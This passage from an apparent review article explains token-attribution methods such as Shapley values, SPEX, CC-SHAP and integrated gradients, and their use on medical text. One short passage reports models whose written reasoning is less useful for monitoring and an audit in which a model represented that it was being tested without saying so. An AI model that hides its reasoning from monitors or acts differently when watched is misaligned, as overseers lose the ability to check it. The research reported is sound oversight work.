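Another approach is to list the interactions themselves. A text of 400 tokens has 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million triples, so checking every combination soon becomes impossible. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *SPEX*, short for Spectral Explainer, by assuming that only a few combinations matter. They write the value function as a Fourier sum:

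$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Each set of tokens $T$ has a coefficient $F(T)$, which is added to or subtracted from the model's output, and the sign flips whenever a token from $T$ is added to or removed from the input. These coefficients differ from the joint effects in the table above, but either list can be converted into the other. If most coefficients are close to zero, a short list of the large ones describes the model's behaviour on all $2^n$ coalitions.

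This form also shows exactly what the usual attributions discard. The Banzhaf value of a token is $-2F(\{i\})$, so it uses only the token's own coefficient. The Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

A token's Shapley value doesn't depend on the coefficients for pairs of tokens. In the chest-pain note, the coefficients for "no" alone and for "no" and "pain" together have the same magnitude (0.094) and opposite signs, but changing the pair's coefficient wouldn't change any of the three Shapley values.

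SPEX finds the large coefficients in four steps:

1. Mask the text in patterns chosen so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, each containing the sum of many. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the patterns with certain tokens switched on or off. Each switch flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which tokens belong to its set.
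3. Treat the resulting string of signs as a message that identifies the set, and decode it with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication. The code tolerates some noise from the smaller coefficients.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from all the bins and repeat until no more can be decoded.

In the main experiments, DistilBERT classified the reviews and a small Llama 3.2 model answered the questions. SPEX needed about 35,000 model calls for a text of 400 units and 43,000 for one of 1,000 to 2,000. Kang and colleagues then masked each text at random in 10,000 new ways and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicted. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does worse than always guessing the average output scores below 0.

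| Task and length | SPEX | Best additive method | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 512–1,013 words | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The very poor scores in the SHAP column come from a test that is a poor match for Shapley values. The test randomly masks about half of each text, which suits Banzhaf values and other regressions fitted to texts masked this way. For "no chest pain", the best additive fit has an $R^2$ of 0.58 over the eight coalitions, while the exact Shapley values, added to the baseline, reach only 0.17. Noise in the KernelSHAP estimates probably worsened the scores on long texts. Comparison with the best additive method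 is fairer, and it shows a gain from interactions that ranges from large on short reviews to slight on the paragraph questions.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX identified "never fails" as a double negative, while additive methods gave each of the two words a positive score. Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a reworded trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model matched the prompt to the original puzzle and did not account for the change.

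### ProxySPEX: fewer model calls

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a set of tokens had a large coefficient, smaller sets within it usually did too, such as the pairs within a set of three. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one member from an important set were also important.

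Boosted decision trees, which are sums of many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, learn such nested patterns well. ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked texts, trains the trees to predict the results, and computes the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. Keeping about 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls and predicted outputs roughly 15 to 25% better than an additive regression. It kept improving as the number of calls grew, while the additive regression stopped. At the budgets Butler and colleagues tested, a 400-word note would still take 7,000 to 28,000 calls. In their simulations, ProxySPEX's trees also did worse when important interactions contained no smaller ones.

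Both methods produce output that is harder to read than a heat map. SPEX used an average of 86 coefficients for reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, and both teams say that interactions need better displays. A doctor would need a program to pick out the few interactions that matter and show them as phrases.

### Are Shapley values the wrong measure?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that the axioms behind Shapley values don't justify using them for explanation. They mainly criticize additivity, an axiom described as "mathematically convenient" in a game theory textbook they quote. Without additivity, the other axioms would permit a rule that gives an equal share to every word that has any effect, or +0.017 to each word in "no chest pain". But additivity makes intuitive sense mainly for models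 that are already additive.

Their example is a model that multiplies its inputs, which are independent and average zero. Every input then gets the same Shapley value, whatever its size. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5, although a one-unit change in the smaller input moves the output a hundred times as far as a one-unit change in the larger. The equal split makes some sense, since setting either input to zero makes the output zero. The objection about size also doesn't apply to words, which are either present or absent. But Shapley values still divide the joint effects of words equally, which is why the negation was spread over three words.

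Kumar and colleagues also show that attributions depend on how many features the analyst counts. Under conditional removal, adding an exact duplicate of one feature changes the scores of the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Text has a similar problem, because treating "chest pain" as one feature changes the attribution of "no". Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values explain a gap from an average or a baseline, while people ask why one thing happened rather than another. A doctor is unlikely to ask why the model returned 0.15 for this note instead of the 0.10 it returns for a blank page.

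#### Irrelevant words with large scores

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values more broadly in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and related papers. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. They give functions for which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, or assign a relevant feature zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur among yes/no functions with any number of variables.

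The chest-pain model shows a mild form of this problem. Suppose it labels a note cardiac when the score exceeds 0.5, and that the only possible edits are deletions. A set of kept words then guarantees the label "not cardiac" only if it includes "no", and "no" alone is enough. "Chest" and "pain" are therefore irrelevant, but the map shows both in red. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes such results to coalitions that should not count. In this example, those would include "chest pain" without "no".

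For this note, "the word 'no' settles it" is arguably a better explanation than the heat map. The two words are still relevant in the everyday sense, because the model responds strongly to them whenever "no" is missing. In the formal sense, a word is relevant if it helps guarantee the decision, whereas its Shapley value measures how much it changes the score. The proofs show that the two can disagree, but not how often they do in trained models, so *Explainability is NOT a Game* goes too far in calling every Shapley-based tool "fundamentally flawed".

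The definition is also hard to apply to language models. If the other words in a note can be replaced by any words, keeping "no" doesn't guarantee the prediction, because the note could become "no doubt cardiac". Very few small sets of words would guarantee a prediction, and checking them would require testing an enormous number of texts.

#### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study what a user can infer from an attribution about the effect of changing a feature. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another word for efficiency. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

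In their main theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". They prove that no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing across all the models that fit either description. They do this by keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing it far from it, close to the baseline, to give the attribution any value they like.

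The theorem assumes that the models can behave one way near the input and another way far from it, as neural networks can. It also assumes continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. That might cover replacing one word with another from a large vocabulary, but not choosing whether to keep or delete a word.

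The problem exists for deletion too, as a second invented model shows:

| Words present | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| none (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| chest | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| pain | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| no, chest | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| no, pain | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| chest, pain | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| no, chest, pain | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both models have Shapley values of −0.233, +0.117 and +0.167, so their heat maps are identical. But deleting "chest" from the full note raises the first model's score to 0.20 and lowers the second's to 0.10. "Chest" and "pain" reinforce each other in the first model but are largely redundant in the second, and the heat maps don't show this difference.

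Worst cases may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, though they didn't test text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME could do better on tables, but no method beat chance on images. One medical study has already made the mistake they warn about, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that a clinical trial's eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results.

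They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly. A doctor who wants to know whether the score depends on "chest" can find out by deleting the word and running the model once more.

### When the colours can be trusted

Defenders can reply that these results show Shapley values failing at tasks they were never designed for. A Shapley value is an average, and no critic has shown that it is the wrong average. Any method that gives each token one number, including leave-one-out, loses information about interactions between tokens.

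*Shapley in Context* adds a positive argument, that Shapley values behave sensibly whenever the model does. It proves several guarantees for baseline Shapley values, in which fixed neutral text replaces missing words:

- If a word never lowers the output in any context, compared with its neutral replacement, its attribution isn't negative.
- If one word scores at least as high as another in the same position in every context, its attribution is at least as high too.
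- If one word in a text always has at least as much effect as another, it gets at least as large an attribution.
- If a word always adds at least as much to one model's output as to another's, its attribution in the first model is at least as large.

The proofs are short because an average of non-negative numbers can't be negative. A further condition, for comparing different words across different models, does not hold.

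The examples use FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. In a sentence reporting "strong earnings", "strong" gets +0.95 and "earnings" gets +0.05. With "stable earnings", "stable" gets +0.57 and "earnings" gets +0.34. The weaker adjective gets less credit, as the second guarantee requires, and "earnings" gets more because "stable" is vague without it.

Additivity, the axiom that Kumar and colleagues consider least natural, lets a heat map compare two classes. Subtracting a word's attribution for one class from its attribution for another gives its exact Shapley value for the difference between the two classes' scores. A map could therefore show which words favour pneumonia over heart failure, a comparison much closer to the kind of question doctors ask.

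These guarantees hold only if a word never raises the score in one context and lowers it in another, and *Shapley in Context* mostly relies on what a finance reader would expect of a word rather than checking every context. Negation breaks this condition for "chest", which raises the score in three of its four contexts but lowers it when added to "no pain", so the sign of its attribution isn't guaranteed. "No" doesn't raise the score in any of its four contexts, so the guarantee covers its blue shading but not the red shading on the other two words.

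Even when an attribution's sign is guaranteed, the single number can hide a large interaction between words. In another example from the same paper, a model assigns companies to industries. Adding "lending" to a company's description raises the probability of "finance" by 66 percentage points, but by only 30 points if the description also contains "AI". The attribution for "lending" is +0.48, or 48 points, which matches neither case.

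A program that uses permutation sampling already calculates these separate changes before averaging them, so it could show their range without extra model calls. For "chest", the changes range from −0.05 to +0.50, with an average of +0.117. For "no", they range from −0.65 to 0.

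## Does a heat map show how the model reasoned?

Even a map of the full range of each word's effects would show only how the score changes when words are missing. A doctor looking at the blue "no" might believe that the word lowered the model's score, that the model treated it as a denial of chest pain, and that one step inside the model detected a symptom and a later step cancelled it. The doctor infers the last two from knowing how people read. The Shapley value supports only the first, and only as an average over incomplete notes under one removal method.

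### Different models, same map

Two invented triage models, A and B, both return the original eight scores for "no chest pain" and its fragments. Both use the same two lists of scores. The list for symptom words gives 0.10 for none, 0.20 for "chest", 0.30 for "pain" and 0.80 for both. The list for negated symptom words gives 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15, in the same order. Model A uses the negated list only when "no" comes directly before a symptom word, while Model B uses it if "no" appears anywhere in the note.

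Deleting words from "no chest pain" never moves "no" from the front, so the models agree on every coalition. Their Shapley values, Banzhaf values, leave-one-out scores and interactions must therefore be identical, because all are calculated from the same eight numbers. Extra model calls on fragments of this note would not help distinguish the models.

Suppose another patient's note reads "chest pain, no fever", and "fever" has no effect of its own. Model A returns 0.80 and Model B returns 0.15. A doctor who concluded from the first map that the model understands negation would be dangerously wrong about Model B. Testing a second note exposes the difference, and an audit of a diagnostic model can include such pairs of notes.

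Some differences between models don't show up even then. Model C might give the same score as Model A on every possible note but score the symptoms before looking for a "no", while Model A looks for the "no" first. Changing the text can't distinguish them, so evidence about the order of their steps has to come from inside the models. A doctor may never need to know which one is running, since their scores always agree, but a claim about the model's steps depends on which one it is.

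### When the model writes its reasoning first

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Part of a word's influence then passes through text that the model has generated. For an input $x$, reasoning $r$ and answer $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Removing a word from the note can change the reasoning a model writes, or how it answers given that reasoning. Suppose a note contains "no chest pain", and the model writes "the patient denies chest pain" 95% of the time and "the patient reports chest pain" the other 5%. Deleting "no" reverses these shares. Suppose also that the final answer depends only on the written sentence, and that the probability of "cardiac" is 0.10 after the denial and 0.80 after the report. If the model writes new reasoning each time, deleting "no" raises the overall probability of "cardiac"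 from 0.135 to 0.765. If the tester keeps the original reasoning and scores only the answer, deleting "no" does not change the probability.

A heat map made with the reasoning held fixed would therefore leave "no" uncoloured, although the word almost always decides the answer. That map is correct about the word's direct effect, but showing its total effect requires a map made with new reasoning, so readers need to know which kind they are looking at.

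The model's reasoning is also text, so its steps can be scored too. *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (Gao, 2023) proposed this after observing that models sometimes seemed to ignore parts of their reasoning. A commenter objected that Shapley values let a coalition form in any order, while order matters in language. For words in a note, this objection is partly a misunderstanding, because each restored word returns to its original position. The objection is stronger for reasoning, where a coalition may keep one step but drop an earlier step that it depends on.

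Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid such gaps by having the model write everything after the removed step again. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. Then they compare the final answers with those the model reaches when the original sentence stays in:

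$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with and without $S_i$. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The result is closer to leave-one-out than to a Shapley value, but unlike in leave-one-out, the model rewrites the rest of the text.

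Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten hard mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. But calculations seemed to matter most in a simpler test, in which they stopped the model after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. A calculation may be necessary for the answer, but once the model has adopted a plan, it will often produce that calculation anyway.

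In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four bits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. In the thirteenth sentence, the model switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

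Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. This is meant to isolate direct effects, whereas rewriting the text captures total effects. The two measures had an average rank correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial because the measures capture partly different things and rewriting adds noise. But a heat map of the reasoning would still look quite different depending on which measure was used, and twenty solutions from one model aren't enough to show which is more useful.

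Solutions average 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per solution. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues present a method that requires less computation, AttriCoT, in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It estimates how each step affects the log-probability of later text, and the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

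All these methods score only the reasoning that the model writes down. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether that text reflects how the model reaches its answer. Some of its tests cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake. If the answer stays the same despite the mistake, the model probably didn't rely on that step.

The concern has grown since then. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. For such models, a map of the written steps could be accurate and still miss much of the reasoning.

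### Comparing an answer with the model's own explanation

A doctor can also ask a chat model to explain its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, designed a measure called CC-SHAP to check whether the model draws on the same parts of the input when it answers and when it explains:

1. Estimate every input token's Shapley value for each token of the answer.
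2. Turn the values into shares, $r_j = \phi_j / \sum_i |\phi_i|$, and average them over the answer's tokens.
3. Repeat both steps for the explanation.
4. Take the cosine of the angle between the two lists of shares.

A result of 1 means the input tokens contribute in the same proportions to both texts, and −1 means their contributions are exactly opposite.

Parcalabescu and Frank call this self-consistency rather than faithfulness, and use the same term for earlier tests that edit the input and compare the outputs. A model might use one set of internal parameters to answer and another to explain, and both could happen to depend on the same words. The explanation would then match the answer without describing how the model reached it. In their view, similar contributions are necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

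The chest-pain note also casts doubt on "necessary". If the answer is "not cardiac", the shares are +0.45 for "no", −0.23 for "chest" and −0.32 for "pain". Suppose the model explains, "The patient has no chest pain", and the three words contribute equally to that sentence (+0.33 each). CC-SHAP is then −0.09, because "chest" and "pain" make the answer less likely but make the explanation more likely to mention them. The explanation could still be accurate for Model A.

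Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. On the three tasks they report most fully, average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions, and scores showed no clear trend with model size. Results varied widely between the earlier tests. On one task, the share of the same Llama 2 model's explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 often scored 0% or 100% on these tests because its output barely changed when the input was edited. CC-SHAP avoids this weakness because it doesn't edit the input.

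CC-SHAP bases its estimates on only $2p+1$ coalitions for $p$ tokens, or 201 for a 100-token prompt. In Yang and colleagues' test, about that few coalitions gave unstable word rankings. Parcalabescu and Frank report very little variation when they repeated one task three times on seven models. This suggests that averages over 100 examples are fairly stable, but the score for any one explanation could still be noisy.

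### Testing SHAP on features inside a model

One option for describing the computation is to apply SHAP to the model's internal features instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October 2026, does this for GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, as it processes one-sentence film reviews. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts the activity at one layer into 32,768 features, and only a few are active at a time.

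The experiment has several steps:

1. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features at a review's last token whether the review is positive.
2. Compute SHAP values for the features in the probe's predictions and average them over 2,000 reviews.
3. Raise one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measure how far the model shifts between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.
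4. Check whether features with larger SHAP values have larger effects, and whether the signs agree.

The main comparison covers 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had a non-zero weight in a linear probe. These are the rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement:

| Comparison with the effect on GPT-2 | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
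|---|---|---|
| Size of SHAP value and size of effect | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| SHAP value and effect, with signs | −0.054 | −0.157 |
| Probe's own weights and effect, with signs | 0.410 | – |

The correlations for size are statistically significant but modest, and those for SHAP's direction are indistinguishable from zero. In ten smaller samples of 20 features each, the correlation for size with the linear probe averaged a similar 0.264, but none of the correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

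The SHAP values probably did poorly on direction, and much worse than the probe's plain weights, because they were averaged over reviews. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$, the SHAP value of feature $j$ in one review is $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average over 100 background reviews. Averaging over the 2,000 test reviews gives $w_j(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$. Both averages come from random samples of the same collection of reviews, so their difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. Multiplying the weight by that difference makes the sign of the result close to random too, even when the weight has the right sign. This argument is exact only for the linear probe.

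SHAP values for individual reviews are closer to a heat map, which also explains one text at a time. The same study compared them with the effect of switching each feature off in 100 reviews. Among the features active in a review, the correlation with the linear probe was 0.144 for direction and 0.202 for size. With the neural network, it was 0.094 for direction and 0.077 for size. The SHAP values therefore gave a little information about the direction of features' effects in individual texts.

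Even these figures don't apply directly to heat maps of words. SHAP explained the probe, but the experiment measured effects on GPT-2, which may not use the information that the probe found. A token heat map doesn't have this problem, because its values come from running the model itself on altered text. The weak correlations are therefore stronger evidence against treating a probe's explanation as an explanation of the model than against Shapley values for words.

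With the neural-network probe, scores from SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects. Two heat maps that look alike may therefore share the same error.

The study also edited 100 pairs of sentences and checked whether SHAP could find the features whose activity had changed. When the edit added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", a changed feature outscored an unchanged one 79% of the time. When the edit deleted the only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance, even though GPT-2's output usually moved in the expected direction. A token heat map also can't colour a symptom that the note never mentions.

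### Explaining the mechanism itself

Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the steps between a model's input and output. For the chest-pain note, a mechanistic account would show whether the model joined "no" to "chest pain" before estimating the risk, and so would distinguish Model A from Model C. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in a range of situations.

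Tracing every step of a large model is a much bigger task, and teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from it. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms fully by breaking networks into interpretable components. According to Lindsey, this has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

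Newer tools show parts of the model's computation without explaining all of it. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe work they present as preliminary on an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, including intermediate results that appear in neither the input nor the answer. An input heat map can't show these results because it only colours words in the note.

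Another tool turns a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not faithful descriptions, so even a fluent description still needs independent checks. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

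In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, someone would still have to turn what millions of neurons respond to into an explanation of a single answer, short enough for a doctor to have time to read.

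## How do these heat maps perform on medical text?

Much of the evidence so far comes from film reviews and short questions. Medical text has more technical words, more fixed headings and long lists of symptoms that the patient doesn't have. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, compared three explanation methods on abstracts of medical studies. For their model, they fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical writing, to judge whether a study's methods were rigorous.

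They explained the model's output for 200 abstracts, or 80,901 tokens, using SHAP's partition explainer, integrated gradients, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They drew the abstracts equally from each tenth of the model's probability range, so the sample had many uncertain cases. The model was right on 70.5% of the sample, compared with 87.9% of its validation data.

### How integrated gradients works

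Integrated gradients averages each token's gradient along a path from a baseline text, here a row of padding tokens, to the real one. The in-between steps are possible because embeddings are vectors, which a program can mix in any proportion. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $x'_i$ for the baseline's embedding in the same position. The attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

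Zhou and colleagues approximated the integral with 30 steps. With enough steps, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the real text and its output for the baseline, as Shapley values do.

The method comes from the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's idea to quantities that vary continuously. All the words are added together, at a strength $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, rather than one at a time. Suppose the chest-pain model responded to words at strength $t$ as if each were present with probability $t$. The slope for "no" would then be $-0.10t - 0.55t^2$, and its average over all strengths would be −0.233, which equals the Shapley value. A real network may not respond this way to half-strength words, which never occur in text, so the two methods can disagree even when both calculations are exact.

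### Equal scores from different words

Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness with a version of AOPC, the average change in output as the highest-ranked tokens are masked. They masked tokens with positive and negative attributions separately. When they masked the negative ones, they counted a rise in the probability of "rigorous" as a success.

| Explainer | All tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
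|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP partition explainer | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, given token positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, given the tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

SHAP and integrated gradients scored almost the same overall, but their attributions for individual tokens had a correlation of only 0.367, so one set accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.275, though that may partly reflect the many nearly colourless words in each abstract. The ordinary correlation depends more on large values, so the two maps probably differ in their darkest words too.

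Two quite different maps can have the same AOPC. If an abstract contains "randomized" twice, one method may rank the first occurrence highest and the other the second, and masking either could have a similar effect. The score is also an average over 200 abstracts, so each method may have done better on different ones. A reader who sees only one map can't tell which of its dark words the other method would have scored low, and this test gives no reason to prefer either method.

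Some of the disagreement probably comes from the settings. The model gave the starting point, a row of padding tokens, an 11.7% probability of being a rigorous study, while 41.5% of the sampled studies were rigorous. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a low starting probability may inflate the attributions of words that favour "rigorous". The partition explainer also used only 86 altered texts for a 512-token abstract, too few to score most tokens separately.

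The two methods agreed better on general themes. When Zhou and colleagues added up each token's attributions across all 200 abstracts, both methods highlighted words about study design, such as "cohort", "pilot", "randomly" and "blind". These totals are better evidence of what influences the classifier in general than of why it made a particular prediction.

GPT-4o did badly despite having plenty of data. It received the classifier's output with each token masked in turn, chose another 100 to 300 combinations of tokens to mask, and then wrote an attribution for every token. A short program could have calculated leave-one-out scores from the first set of results alone, so GPT-4o failed at turning the results into attributions. It was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per abstract. A current model could write that program, but the result is still a good reason to test a chat model's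 own list of important words before accepting it.

### Opposite signs in dementia transcripts

In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) found even less agreement in a BERT model that detects dementia from speech. The model reads a transcript of a person describing the "Cookie Theft" picture, a standard test image. The transcript sits inside a template that ends with "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask token, and the model predicts the diagnosis by filling in the mask. Five trained copies were right on an average of 83% of the 48 test transcripts.

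Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used integrated gradients to find the ten words that pushed the model most strongly towards dementia and the ten that pushed it most strongly away. They applied SHAP's partition explainer to the same transcripts. Only 11 of the 20 words had the same sign under both methods, when about 10 would match by chance. "Cookies", for example, counted as evidence for dementia under integrated gradients and against it under SHAP. The rank correlation was 0.362, which could easily arise by chance with so few words.

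The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method, because the integrated-gradients figures are averages over five copies of the model and the SHAP figures come from one. Attributions differed considerably between the copies. "Reach" had the highest average attribution, 0.254, with a standard deviation of 0.190 across copies.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde tested only integrated gradients for faithfulness, and the results were poor. Masking the 5% of tokens that most favoured dementia lowered the probability of dementia by only 0.008, but masking the top half raised it by 0.032. Restoring the top half of the tokens to a masked transcript lowered the probability by 0.092, whereas in an ordinary BERT classifier with almost the same accuracy it raised the probability by 0.122. So the same attribution method can be much less faithful for one model than for another with similar accuracy on the same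 task.

Neither method gave doctors much useful information. The highest-ranked words were mostly objects and actions in the picture, conversational words such as "well" and "okay", and transcription artifacts. Integrated gradients scored "uh" as evidence against dementia, although hesitation can be a sign of cognitive impairment.

### When the highlighted words look sensible

The dementia maps at least look odd enough to make a reader suspicious. In other studies the highlighted words make clinical sense, and researchers have sometimes taken that as evidence that the model works properly.

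In *Training Language Models for Estimating Priority Levels in Ultrasound Examination Waitlists*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) were fairly cautious about these heat maps. They trained several models on 2,335 written requests to estimate how urgently a patient at a Tokyo hospital needed an ultrasound, and tested them on 204. The best was JMedRoBERTa, a small model for Japanese medical text. Its rank correlation with the priorities radiologists originally assigned was 0.254, compared with 0.221 for a radiologist who rated the same requests again later.

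When Masayoshi and colleagues used SHAP to investigate the model's errors, they found that it didn't always highlight clinically meaningful tokens, and that the same word could have very different values in different requests. The variation isn't necessarily a fault, since a word's effect depends on its context. They presented three requests whose maps they considered informative. In one, a patient needed a scan before planned surgery on an aneurysm. The model gave it a priority of about 4, while two radiologists rated it 3 and 2. The highlighted words included "ruptured" and "suspected pseudoaneurysm", so the researchers suggest that the model may react to emergency words without fully considering the context.

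That explanation is plausible, but the map also highlights "preoperative evaluation", the phrase from which a radiologist would infer that the surgery is planned. Deleting "ruptured" and running the model again would be a better test. The three maps were also chosen because they made sense, so they aren't evidence of how often the maps do.

Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, studied 1,348 sessions from a German crisis text line for young people. Their classifier, built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, sorted sessions into three groups: no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and more advanced planning or behaviour. It was right 79% of the time. SHAP linked suicidal thoughts with self-reference, negation and expressions of low self-esteem, and linked the most serious group with absolutist language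 as well.

The match with earlier research on suicidal language makes the list more plausible, but it doesn't show which words the classifier used, because that research describes how people at risk write. Thomas and colleagues describe the match as "validating our results", but they report no deletion test or other check of faithfulness. To protect privacy, they published heat maps only for invented conversations, so readers can't compare the shading with a real case.

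Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026) made a similar inference in *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a BERT model for clinical notes, on check-up notes from 1,733 children diagnosed with speech-language delay and an equal number of matched children without the diagnosis. On held-out notes, the model scored a random note from a diagnosed child above a random note from an undiagnosed child 98% of the time. The partition explainer's top phrases included "expressive speech delay" and "speech delay", which Shu and colleagues took as confirmation that the model's decisions were "grounded in clinically relevant reasoning".

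These phrases nearly state the answer, so almost any accurate model would depend on them. A program that searched for "speech delay" and ignored whether the note denied it or was describing an older brother could produce the same list. The model's accuracy makes it unlikely that it misreads many routine notes this way, but the phrase list adds little evidence of that.

#### Checking for keyword matching

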